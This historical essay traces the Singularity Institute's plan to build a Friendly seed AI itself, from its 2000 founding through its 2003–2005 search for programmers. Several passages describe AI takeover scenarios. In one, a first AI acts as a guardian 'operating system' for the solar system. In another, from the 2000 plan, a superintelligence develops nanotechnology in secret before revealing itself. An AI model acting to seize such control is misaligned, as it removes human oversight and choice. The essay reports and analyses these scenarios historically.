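# Why the Singularity Institute Gave Up Its Plan to Build Friendly AI Itself

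## What the Singularity Institute was and why it meant to build an AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small nonprofit whose founders intended to write the first smarter-than-human AI themselves and make it benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded it in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013 and still uses that name. It never assembled the team that was meant to write the AI.

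Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropy list, an email forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which draws on tax filings and archived web pages, dates the Institute's founding to 27 July 2000; Wikipedia's article on the Institute (2005) gives 22 July. The Institute gave its main purpose on its US tax return as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" and kept that wording through 2006.

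The Institute had a small staff and budget. It hired its second full-time employee, the executive director Tyler Emerson, in March 2004, and took on a second researcher, the British software engineer Michael Wilson, that June. A three-month fund drive the same year raised $35,000. In February 2005 the Institute moved to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived, and the following winter the investor Peter Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000. Money stayed tight even after the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, had grown to about 1,000 attendees. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) included securing lines of credit among its tasks, because payroll and event rentals caused recurring cash shortages.

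The change of name had little to do with the plan to build an AI. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the Institute agreed to give up the word "Singularity". MIRI (2013) added that researchers disliked the idea of working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that the new name suited a shift toward technical research. It described its mission as unchanged, quoting the 2011 plan's aim of ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". But that wording did not specify who would create the intelligence.

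### Seed AI, the intelligence explosion and Friendliness

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. The Institute wanted to write a seed AI rather than a finished AGI. Seed AI is Yudkowsky's term for a program that improves itself by rewriting its own source code. LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, describes a seed AI as starting with minimal intelligence and reaching or passing the human level over many rounds of rewriting, without human help. The programmers have to get only the first version right, which is partly why a handful of people could consider doing the job themselves.

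*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) credits I. J. Good with proposing in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The smarter machines would then find further improvements, and by repeating this they would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion.

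"Friendly AI" was the Institute's name for an AI that is good for humanity after improving itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it by conduct. Whatever its internal design, an AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world should act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. By 2010 the definition was based on motive instead, and a Friendly AI was one whose benevolent motivations were "reliably stable under self-improvement".

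That stability is a demanding requirement, because a seed AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, and none of them can be allowed to have catastrophic effects. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that most goals would survive if the AI could correctly predict the results of its changes. Their example was Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. They thought the hard part was choosing the right goals at the outset, because human values are far more complicated than people realize.

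An unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals are not good for humanity, whatever its makers intended. It could harm people without bearing them any ill will, because a superintelligent AI might use energy and materials that people need to live.

### The argument for building first

Yudkowsky made the case in pieces, over about a decade. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had held the title of director of research at the Institute, complained of this in an October 2010 post carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He had found no clear logical argument for what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", so he constructed one. The idea was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a design for provable safety will very probably end the human race. The case for building first combines that fear with a plan. It runs as follows, put together from the Institute's own papers.

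1. An AI that can improve itself would quickly outgrow all its rivals. (Empirical: a forecast about technology.)
2. The first such AI would therefore settle the future. (Empirical, and dependent on the speed forecast.)
3. Most of the people trying to build one would not make it safe. (Empirical: a forecast about people.)
4. Nobody can add safety to such an AI afterwards. (Empirical: a claim about engineering.)
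5. So the people who see the danger must build the first one. (Strategic.)

Yudkowsky and colleagues forecast rapid progress because they thought software was what held AI back. If so, by the time someone writes the missing program, there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it very fast. They also saw no reason to think that human intelligence is near any ceiling, since humans are only the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could. But they acknowledged diminishing returns, because an AI would find the easiest improvements first, and conceded that the rate is hard to estimate. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the point at length in 2008.

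Speed matters because it can leave later minds far behind the first. By 2006 Yudkowsky was writing of a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome depends on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. He compared this to humans, who got only a little ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. *Creating Friendly AI* had already described how a first AI might make its lead permanent. Yudkowsky reasoned that if new superintelligences keep appearing, one of them will eventually be an aggressor, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades. A Friendly AI that arrived before the others could act as a kind of operating system for the solar system, letting people live as they liked but preventing anyone from launching a hostile successor.

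Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether other builders would be careful. In 2001 he trusted them up to a point. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to handle Friendliness well, and he preferred relying on that to relying on a committee of distinguished scientists. By 2006 he had lost that confidence. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined researchers who reach a working AI by accumulating algorithms that happen to succeed, without deeply understanding how the whole system works, and who still believe it will be friendly. He argued that people could survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI if they recognized their ignorance, and that catastrophe would come from mistakenly believing that their AI would be friendly. His evidence was that earlier AI researchers had expected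 intelligence from their programs on equally vague grounds, which supports a worry about overconfidence better than it supports a forecast about most builders.

The claim that safety cannot be added later follows from the view that an AI's goals are inseparable from its whole design. This view appears in a reply to the AI researcher Shane Legg in the comments under the 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." On this view, a team that postponed the problem would finish sooner only by building a different and dangerous machine. The Institute also could not count on handing a finished theory to another project at the last minute, because that project might already have settled on a design with no place for it.

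Someone could accept all of these forecasts and still reject the conclusion. The alternatives were to get AI banned or regulated, or to convert the leading project instead of racing it. Yudkowsky considered these in 2001. He thought a ban was impossible because computing power would keep getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of a lone hacker. He thought regulation would probably write a bad theory of safety into law, and that no court could verify that a project had followed a good one in substance. But he did not reject conversion. *Creating Friendly AI* listed persuading other projects to adopt Friendly AI and spreading the theory as widely as possible among the Institute's activities, alongside its own project. In 2001, building an AI itself was thus the Institute's preference, not yet a last resort. It becomes necessary only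 for someone who has given up on the other builders, and even then only if the Institute's team had a real chance of finishing ahead of them.

### Why the team was to be small and closed

The first plan was open-source, but a note later added to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky's strategy document of January 2000, already describes a seed AI "designed by a private research team". The stated reason was that a better understanding of seed AI might have reduced the resources needed.

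*Creating Friendly AI* gives a fuller argument that a few people could win. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to create an AI as a line far above the human level that slowly sinks as computers get faster. He pictured the AI projects of the day as peaks of different heights below it, and the first to succeed would be the tallest, which the line reaches first. If AI arrives this way, the ability of a project's best minds matters much more than the size of its staff or budget. Caution would not slow the team much either, because Yudkowsky expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on its Friendliness.

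The same picture implies a deadline, because faster computers lower the intelligence needed to build an AI but not the intelligence needed to work out how to make it Friendly. With enough computing power, builders could breed an AI by directed evolution instead of designing it, and a project that skipped Friendliness would then finish ahead of those that did not. Under those conditions, Yudkowsky wrote, humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. A small, very able group therefore had its best chance early, while building an AI was still too hard for most people.

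Secrecy follows from these premises too. Much of what a team learns while building a Friendly AI would be just as useful for building an AI with other goals, or with goals that nobody had thought through. If the first AI determines the future, publishing such results helps less careful teams catch up. At first, though, the Institute published its ideas. In May 2001 it released a short book on how a seed AI might work, and *Creating Friendly AI* followed in June.

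Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who wanted AI designs to be open source, found the Institute's position puzzling. He wrote that its leader had expressed contempt for politics, yet held that AI must obey strict constraints, which only governments could enforce. Hibbard asked whether the Institute intended to create a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments acted. *Creating Friendly AI* suggests that the answer was close to yes, except that the AI would decide for itself whether taking control was right. Yudkowsky answered the question of who he was to say what Friendliness is with "Absolutely nobody!", and explained that a mature AI would give its programmers' morality no more weight than anyone else's. But this reassures only people who already trust the programmers to have built such an AI, and outsiders can't check the work of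 a closed team.

### What became of the plan

Goertzel pointed out that anyone who accepts the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI projects, or even publish theory about how to build them, until a provably safe design exists. He gave this as the reason the Institute's research group was doing no practical AGI work in 2010. That year Yudkowsky and colleagues described the Institute as "too small to carry out all the needed research ourselves" and hoped to start research programmes that others would join. According to notes from February 2011, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky would attend an AGI conference to make the connections needed for a Friendly AI team "down the line". The Institute was by then more than ten years old and still had no such team. The Singularity Institute's plan of August 2011 lists dozens of tasks, from visiting mathematics olympiads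 to publishing a whistleblower policy, but none of them involves writing an AI.

The plan faded gradually rather than ending with a single decision, as the statements of purpose on the tax returns, collected in Timelines, show. In 2007 "create" became "develop". From 2010 the Institute's stated purpose was to develop "the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI. From 2013 to 2015 MIRI listed four purposes, the last of which was to implement a smarter-than-human intelligence itself, "as necessary". Wording written for a government form is poor evidence of the organisation's daily work, but it shows that MIRI never formally renounced the aim in those years. Yudkowsky had not dropped it either. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, "so our mission: just go do ...".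 The strategy he described was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems and to find the money to pay them.

Several things could explain why the Institute had no team to build the AI. It may never have had the money, in which case the plan should have revived as donations grew. It may have had the money but found no one it considered good enough. Secrecy may have deprived it of the colleagues and reputation it needed to attract such people. The theory of Friendliness may have been so difficult that there was never anything for programmers to program. Or other groups may have moved so far ahead that the Institute no longer had a serious chance of finishing first. These explanations overlap, because a harder problem requires rarer people, who are harder to recruit without published work to show them. But they do not all cover the same years. Rivals that pulled ahead in the 2010s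 cannot explain why the Institute had no team in 2005.

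## The first plans, 1999–2001: from open source to a closed team

Yudkowsky had a design for an AI almost two years before he had an organisation to build it. In September 1998 he announced a half-finished draft of *Coding a Transhuman AI* on an email list. Max More, another member, had doubted that an AI as smart as a human would lead to one much smarter. In response, Yudkowsky tried to write down every principle that would affect the outcome.

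Yudkowsky thought earlier researchers had failed because they looked for a few simple principles of intelligence. His AI would be a large collection of "domdules", short for domain modules, each covering one subject, such as chess or vision. *The Plan to Singularity* briefly describes how they would work. Each domdule would have data structures representing the things in its domain, and small pieces of code to notice simple facts about them, such as similarities and causes. It would connect those facts to the AI's goals, which Yudkowsky counted as understanding, and could also invent a design to meet a given goal. If a programmer wrote a domdule for cash flow, an AI that already knew how to look for anomalies could soon find them in a company's accounts.

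The most important domdule was the one for source code. People have a visual cortex but nothing similar for programs, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" would have a natural aptitude for programming, the skill it needed to improve itself. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to circuit design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt anyone had made at an artificial mind, which reassured him because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain.

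By March 1999 he wanted a foundation to turn the design into code, and he asked for "a few $M in seed money". The money would pay him and perhaps a few others to finish the design, pay someone to approach Silicon Valley's tycoons, and fund a website to recruit a "Manhattan-Project-like number of programmers" through open source. Anyone may read, use and change the code of open-source software, and volunteers often write much of it. A list member who replied on 23 March advised him to start smaller, since nobody lets an architect begin with a skyscraper. Lenat and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had both used early, modest successes to win support for large projects.

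Yudkowsky did start on something smaller, though for a different reason. In June 1999 he wrote that the AI needed massive hardware, volunteers who could write a new kind of software, and the will of the computing community. He feared that ordinary programs no longer needed faster chips, so chipmakers would lose the money to develop them. He was therefore designing a programming language for software that gets better, not just faster, with more computing power.

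### What *The Plan to Singularity* proposed

The plan of January 2000 was to build AI before the arrival of nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky estimated that, at the current rate of progress, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 or earlier, and AI around 2020. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world in between. AI therefore had to arrive about ten years sooner. He set 2010 as the target but preferred 2005.

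He thought no single project with a realistic budget could write a mind that fast, so the plan was to start an industry. The Institute would write the core of an AI, give it away, and let companies and volunteers build the rest, much as they had created the Web's content. It would promote the AI on the deliberately mundane grounds that it made software cheaper to write and debug.

1. Flare Zero, a stripped-down version of the new programming language, simple enough for someone other than Yudkowsky to lead.
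2. Aicore One, an AI framework that programmers could build into ordinary software. It would be at least as capable as Eurisko but unable to redesign itself.
3. Fuller versions of Flare and Aicore, with AIs around the world pooling what they learned.
4. A self-optimizing compiler. A compiler turns a program into instructions that a machine can run, and this one would understand programs well enough to rewrite them, including its own code.
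5. Aicore Three, whose domdules would link up without human help.
6. Elisson, the seed AI, which the Institute would run on a rented supercomputer if its own machines were too weak.

Yudkowsky hoped to release Flare Zero within a year and did not expect Aicore to have many users for at least four years. That left six years for everything else, and he saw no point in scheduling them in detail.

Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years, with one developer on Flare and himself on Aicore. Around $10 million would pay for full teams, professional writers and a paid evangelist. With $100 million to $1 billion, the Institute "should definitely be able to make it". By these estimates, the Institute's fund drives of 2004 to 2006 were large enough for only the first two programmers. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a couple of dozen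 people could probably reach the goal with unlimited time. In his view, lack of money made the plan slow, and the deadline meant that a slow plan would fail.

He was less worried about talent. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's estimate that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects", and hoped that much of this was already done. The plan did not depend on finding another genius, because he believed his existing ideas were enough. But he wanted somebody else to run the organisation. He was "extremely reluctant" to act as its founder and thought suitable people should not be hard to find.

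### The change to a private team

The open-source plan lasted less than a year. In May 2000 Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." On 1 September, weeks after the Institute's founding, he marked large parts of the plan obsolete, according to Timelines. In a note, he replaced open-source development with a private team, said that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary, and compressed the whole sequence of technologies into three stages of a seed AI. He credited the new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* for his lower estimate of the resources needed. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now thought.

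Yudkowsky put it more bluntly in January 2001. Instead of waiting for the whole human race to pool its computers, he wrote, "I figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", meaning a cluster of ordinary computers. Part of his argument was that neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in one massively parallel step what a fast chip could do in a series of steps. Much of the brain's apparent power is therefore used to make up for its slow parts. On this reasoning he cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. If he started from the 10^17 operations per second mentioned in the same message, the new estimate was 10^13 or 10^14.

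Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked Yudkowsky where the evidence, the project plan and the staffing plan were. He answered that he had said he *thought* he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. He said the Institute would first get tax-exempt status, then work out the design in enough detail for very intelligent engineers to start on it, then find the money and the engineers, and then begin. It got tax-exempt status in April 2001. The change of plan assumed a saving in resources, and that saving depended on a theory that Yudkowsky had not yet turned into anything an engineer could use and that nobody else had checked.

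The fullest explanation came in July 2001, when a list member who posted as "Reason" asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers wrote software together. Yudkowsky replied that he had planned to work that way until he read Eric S. Raymond, the best-known writer on open source, and learned that AI was the wrong kind of project for it. Open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as they did with Linux, its most famous success, which was a new version of an old system. It also needs running code that does something interesting, and an AI might need a great deal of code before it did anything. Finally, open source needs work that loosely connected people can do separately, whereas an AI, at least early on, would need "a very tightly knit team".

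Reason thought this could be overcome. Once someone had mostly finished the top-level design, others could keep dividing it into smaller parts until each was small enough to code. Yudkowsky disagreed that a mind could be divided this way. He thought some pieces might be separate enough to give to a part-time volunteer, though only one working within a closed-source project. But the core would require "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and he expected the problem to grow as they worked on it.

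*The Plan to Singularity* had already cited Raymond at length in favour of open source, and had noted that an AI would take a lot of work before it could do anything. Yudkowsky planned to deal with this by beginning with Flare, whose following would then benefit the AI. In January 2000 he thought that the later modules of an AI "should easily lend" themselves to volunteers, but eighteen months later he thought that nearly everybody involved had to understand the whole. If he was right, the Institute needed a few exceptional people in one place, and thousands of enthusiasts could not replace them. This decision made recruitment the bottleneck before the Institute had tried to hire anyone.

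The reasons Yudkowsky gave in these messages were about how to get the work done. He didn't present secrecy as a safety measure. In the original plan he had been hostile to secrecy, writing that it "usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret", and had proposed publishing the Institute's accounts and everyone's salaries. He also relied on open code as a check on the Institute's own board, which he feared might lose its nerve and start meddling with the AI just before it ran. Because the code was public, the engineers could leave and continue the work elsewhere. A closed project loses that protection unless it replaces it, for example with a contract that lets departing staff take the code with them.

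### Flare

Flare, a programming language, was the part of the first plan that the Institute began. Programs in most languages are text in a fixed format, but as the Singularity Institute (2001) described it, a Flare program and its data would both be XML, a format of nested, labelled elements similar to the one used for web pages. The Institute called the language "annotative" because a person or another program could attach a new label to any element without damaging the existing content. The attraction for AI was that Flare would let an AI "introspect and tinker with" its own source code, in Yudkowsky's words, quoted in KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001).

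Yudkowsky never considered Flare essential to the first versions of the AI, which he was prepared to write in Python. He wanted to begin with Flare because it was easier to explain, because somebody else could run it, and because an early success would bring the Institute contacts and credibility. The list member had given similar advice in March 1999. The turn to a private team did not rule out Flare, since Yudkowsky still thought tools could be open-source even if the AI could not.

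Work on the Flare programming language started slowly. In the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky told an impatient questioner that Flare had not reached the top of his to-do list, partly because people kept asking him to write documents. The Singularity Institute launched the project that July under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, who answered only to the Institute's board. The project listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky, who wrote the specifications, and the team hoped to write its first line of code in late August. The Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) opened with a foreword headed "Earth needs Flare" and promised that the language would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. The Institute cancelled the project in 2003.

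Flare looks like the wrong problem to have worked on, and the Institute nearly admitted this at the start. It wrote in its overview of the project that an AI's thought processes have nothing to do with the idioms of the programming language it is written in, and claimed only that existing tools were inadequate. A better language makes it easier to write down an existing design, but Yudkowsky's list of January 2001 shows that the Institute did not have a design yet. Flare was also meant to provide an early success, which the Institute lacked when it went looking for AI programmers in 2003.

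### The belief that a smarter mind would be a better one

Yudkowsky wanted to hurry partly because of nanotechnology, but also because he saw little to fear from the AI. In November 1999 he wrote that he was certainly not worried about seed AI becoming "a nemesis of humanity". In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that people were in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity they got. He also wanted to avoid delay because 150,000 people were dying every day, and he expected a superintelligence to stop these deaths.

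MIRI wrote in a 2024 strategy update that its founders set out to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they believed that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality. If that is true, the builders' moral mistakes matter little, because the AI will outgrow them, and interfering with the AI is more dangerous than neglecting it. This fits Yudkowsky's hostility to "Asimov Laws", the fixed rules the novelist Isaac Asimov imagined for robots. The 1998 contents list of *Coding a Transhuman AI* includes a section against them, and the nightmare scenario he described in 2000 included a board that insisted on them at the last minute.

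MIRI wrote that Yudkowsky found he had been "completely wrong" about this when he first looked into the alignment problem, and that the organisation shifted its focus to alignment around 2003. The change seems to have been more gradual. Even in the plan of January 2000, he wanted Aicore Three to have a safe goal system, with almost all the precautions he would want in a real AI, in case it took off unexpectedly. The Institute's first statement of purpose and *Creating Friendly AI* show that he was working on the problem well before 2003. But he still thought of it as a small problem. In February 2002 he guessed that building a seed AI would be 80% general intelligence, 10% self-improvement and 10% Friendliness.

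That estimate helps explain why he wanted to hire engineers so soon. If Friendliness is a tenth of the work, a team can start on the rest and deal with Friendliness along the way. Most of the team would have nothing to do if they had to wait for somebody to find the theory first.

### Hibbard's objection

Yudkowsky expected governments to be an obstacle. In *The Plan to Singularity* he proposed opposing any attempt to regulate AI, and evading the rules if opposition failed. He thought the project should keep copies of its work offshore and be ready to move to Australia or China. If a government banned AI completely, he wrote, volunteers might have to contribute anonymously and in secret.

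Hibbard's (2003) *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* called the guidelines' neglect of politics a fundamental error. Hibbard agreed that individual researchers, many of them well-meaning, would make the breakthroughs, but he did not think they would keep control of the results. Wealthy organisations would read the research, buy it or hire the researchers, and governments might seize it, as he said they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, not $5,000 desktops, and the owners of those computers to choose the AIs' values. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He thought only a public movement, working through a regulator with powers of enforcement, could make them choose otherwise. He added that the guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined,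 so any rich organisation could claim to be following them.

Much of this depends on how expensive an AI would be. Hibbard's forecast resembles the last stage of Yudkowsky's own first plan, with its budget of up to $1 billion and its rented supercomputer. But if a few people could build one on a cluster of ordinary machines, as Yudkowsky believed by 2001, wealth would give the large organisations little advantage and a regulator would have trouble finding the project. Goertzel, who took part in the discussion that followed, thought the real disagreement was about speed. Hibbard expected years, perhaps decades, between the first human-level AI and an explosive increase in its intelligence, which would give democracies time to act.

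The Institute responded on the mailing lists and asked Hibbard to draft a regulation that a government could enforce, and he did. One defender argued that the guidelines were about minds that work out their own values. Hibbard answered that a mind can derive values only from other values. The defender's argument was a form of the founding belief that intelligence alone could lead a mind to the right values. If that were true, it would matter much less who owned the computer.

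Yudkowsky had prepared a broader reply in *The Plan to Singularity*. He held that the design of the AI's goals was an engineering question and that calling it political would only make things worse. If a vote of the Institute's supporters could settle it, he asked, why not the board, or the government, or every television commentator? He preferred to leave the decision to whoever best understood the AI. Hibbard gave a good answer to this in a later paper, *Open Source AI*. He argued that the designers act on behalf of all humanity whether they like it or not, and that people who act for others become corrupt unless those others can see what they are doing. An open design would let anyone check, and would let many people look for errors in any proof that the AI was safe. He conceded that it would also help malicious and incompetent builders, but answered that democratic governments had the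 resources to build the AI first. This again assumes that progress is slow enough for governments to notice.

Hibbard asked about an AI that takes control before governments can act. The plan of 2000 is clearer on this question, since its intended ending was close to that scenario. The Institute would keep quiet while the new superintelligence developed nanotechnology, probably within days, and the AI would reveal itself only when it could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

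Hibbard did see signs of change. Goertzel had become the Institute's director of research in 2007, and under him it sponsored OpenCog, an open-source AI project that began with code donated by the software company Novamente. Eleven interns worked on it in the summer of 2008. The Institute then lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel gave up the post in 2010. In 2023, MIRI moved much closer to Hibbard's position on government when it adopted as its main objective an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

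## The search for programmers, 2003–2005

The Institute came closest to starting work on its AI between 2003 and 2005. It believed its design was nearly finished, and it publicly looked for programmers to write it. It had very little money for this because it had just lost its main patrons.

Brian and Sabine Atkins had been paying Yudkowsky $24,000 a year to do research and letting him live rent-free on property they owned. In November 2002 they announced that personal financial problems forced them to stop. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, told supporters that an earlier donor had given enough for four more months, and that he would then live on his savings. He estimated that replacing the salary and housing would cost about $32,000 a year. If no money came, he would look for a job that left him energy for some of the work, but he would consider that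 a failure because he thought nobody could realistically do the work part-time. He expected little from large foundations, which in his view had narrow interests, slow funding cycles and committee members who were afraid of looking foolish to each other. He asked instead for introductions to individuals and to small foundations whose founders could decide quickly.

According to Wikipedia's 2005 article on the Institute, 2002 was its best year yet, and its funding had doubled every year. The sums must have been small if losing one couple's support could put the only researcher's salary at risk.

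Yudkowsky still wanted to hire. Timelines records that in April 2003 he told SL4, an email list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to get the programmers' attention with a book about rationality, which he had not yet written. Some people were already offering to help. Eight days later Norm Wilson (2003), in *JOIN*, introduced himself to the list as the founder of a small software company that specialised in parsing, the analysis of the structure of text or code. He had read Yudkowsky's latest paper on AI design, was impressed, and wanted to contribute in his own field. But Yudkowsky wanted people who were harder to find than competent engineers who liked his ideas.

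### The bulletin of May 2004

The Institute took nearly a year to find its executive director, Tyler Emerson. Two months after his appointment, Emerson (2004) wrote in *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin to supporters, that an upcoming software project was the centrepiece of its work. The project aimed to produce "the world's first artificial general intelligence", in the form of a Friendly seed AI.

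In the bulletin, the Institute explained why it had chosen AI over other routes to greater intelligence, such as connecting brains to computers. AI seemed closer, it said, needed fewer resources to start, and was a field in which a small or medium-sized organisation could make more of a difference. The Institute said it would support several projects if it had the money, but for now it could afford only one.

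Emerson wrote that the design was "close to completion". He meant a theoretical framework for a seed AI, derived from Yudkowsky's paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which the Institute had released in April 2002. He described the new version as much more comprehensive and sophisticated than the published one, but outsiders had no way to check this. According to Wikipedia's article, the 2002 paper was still the most detailed public account of the Institute's theory of AI in late 2005. Yudkowsky had made similar announcements in 2000 and 2001. Even a finished framework would not have been a program, and Emerson did not mention any code.

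Emerson acknowledged that the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work, and the Institute would not start a project that could endanger humanity until it had proof that the result would be good. But he thought the theory was far enough along to begin forming the team. The team had two confirmed members, Yudkowsky and someone Emerson did not name.

The search for the rest was "a top priority". Emerson wrote that he was looking for "nothing less than the core team to fulfill our mission". He wanted people who knew both software engineering and cognitive science, and who were also Singularitarians, meaning people committed to bringing about smarter-than-human intelligence. Volunteers who were good enough might be able to start immediately, part-time or full-time.

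The search was the eighth of sixteen items in the bulletin. The first was a website about the failings of Asimov's laws of robotics, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot* that July. Emerson called this project urgent and asked for designers, promoters and writers. The Institute finished the site two days before the film opened, and the technology news site Slashdot linked to it. The Institute could complete a job like this with willing supporters, but it did not think they could write a seed AI.

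### What the Institute asked of a programmer

Emerson sent candidates to "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", a page of requirements on the SL4 list's wiki. Wikipedia dates the release of a job description with a similar title to 1 June 2004, but Emerson had linked to the requirements two weeks earlier. At least one later reader thought Yudkowsky had written them around 2002. Yudkowsky may have revised an older page for the recruitment drive.

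People who discussed the page online around 2010 remembered it mainly as discouraging. One reader recalled Yudkowsky spending several pages explaining that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Another had always associated the page with Reid Barton, who had won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but suspected that Yudkowsky had meant to set the minimum somewhat lower. A third remembered that non-geniuses could donate instead, or try for one of a limited number of places for less able programmers.

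A successful candidate could expect to wait, because Yudkowsky expected to begin coding only "in a few years". "We will probably, but not definitely, end up working in Java", he wrote. Readers found this comically ordinary after so much about genius, and one compared it to planning a time machine and then announcing that the parts would come from Target, the American discount store. Yudkowsky later explained that he had wanted a fast, thoroughly tested language that could use many processors and run in a secure enclosure, and above all one that was not C++. The choice also shows how far he had moved from Flare, the Institute's own language. According to Wikipedia, the Institute gave up Flare because its own analysts concluded that inventing a language for AI only reflected ignorance of the theory the problem required.

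### Whether the bar was too high

The Institute's standards were so demanding because its beliefs about seed AI implied that a bad hire was worse than an empty position. Colleagues can fix a weak programmer's errors in most software projects, but the Institute thought a careless mistake in a self-improving AI's goals could do irreversible harm. It also could not give a weaker recruit some harmless part of the core to work on, because everyone on the team had to understand the whole, as Yudkowsky had argued in *question for the singularity institute people* (2001). And a recruit who learned the design but did not share the Institute's caution could take it elsewhere and build the AI without the safeguards.

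Even so, the Institute had to find out who met the standard, and the page left candidates to judge themselves first. Many able people doubt their ability, and the page gave them a reason not to write in. It was less likely to deter people who wrongly believed they were geniuses, and Yudkowsky came to fear overconfident builders most. A reader who disliked the page's tone partly defended it, writing that most people rarely meet anyone who thinks Friendly AI is easy, but that Yudkowsky met such people constantly.

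Some readers complained about the tone, which one summed up as "only the cool kids can play with us". Others had concluded that the Institute had no use for them. One remembered the message as saying that anyone with an IQ below 9000 should just send money, then admitted that the number was an exaggeration and that the page might not have mentioned IQ. This reader still hoped to help with some very remote part of the problem. Another participant did not see why every part of an AI needed such care from the start, and suggested that someone could design, for example, a component that formed and combined concepts, and let the Friendly AI researchers decide later whether it was fit to use. Yudkowsky had rejected much the same proposal in 2001.

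By early 2010 the Institute's staff accepted that it was losing capable applicants. In an invitation to a residential programme, one of them wrote that more than one brilliant and capable person had failed to get in touch because they weren't sure they were good enough. She asked such people to apply anyway and "let us be the one to say 'no'", because missing a capable applicant would be a much greater loss than the little effort needed to look at an extra application. Yudkowsky replied to the complaints that the page applied only to the final programming team and not to other work for the Institute. He agreed that it needed updating and said he hadn't looked at it in a long while. He also wrote that his colleagues could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

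These complaints came years after the search, from people who had got over their discouragement enough to join the discussion. One of them applied that day. The complaints are good evidence that the page put people off, but they do not show that the Institute lost anyone who could have written a Friendly AI in 2004. High standards for recruits also did not settle who would check the work of the team's most important member. A commenter on the 2012 post *Building toward a Friendly AI team* asked, about a later plan, how a team with only one philosopher would catch his mistakes.

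### The money in 2004

The bulletin that announced the world's first AGI also asked for donations to pay Yudkowsky what Emerson called a "subsistence salary". The Institute wanted major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, which would raise as much as $20,000 in total. The 90-day drive could not begin until the matching money was in place, and so far one donor had pledged $2,000.

Emerson also listed the donors for March and April. Edwin Evans had given $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Five people gave between $10 and $150 a month, for a monthly total of $280, and two others gave $200 each. The donations came to about $9,000, more than three-quarters of it from Evans. Without his gift, donations at this rate would have come to at most about $13,000 a year, little more than half of the $24,000 that the Atkinses had paid Yudkowsky.

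The drive went better than planned and raised $35,000 by October, roughly the $32,000 a year that Yudkowsky had said he needed in 2002. That was not enough to pay a second person on the same terms, let alone a programmer who could get a job at an established software company. The Institute's offer therefore appealed mainly to people who could afford to work for little or nothing, which ruled out many of the people it wanted, whatever they thought of the requirements page.

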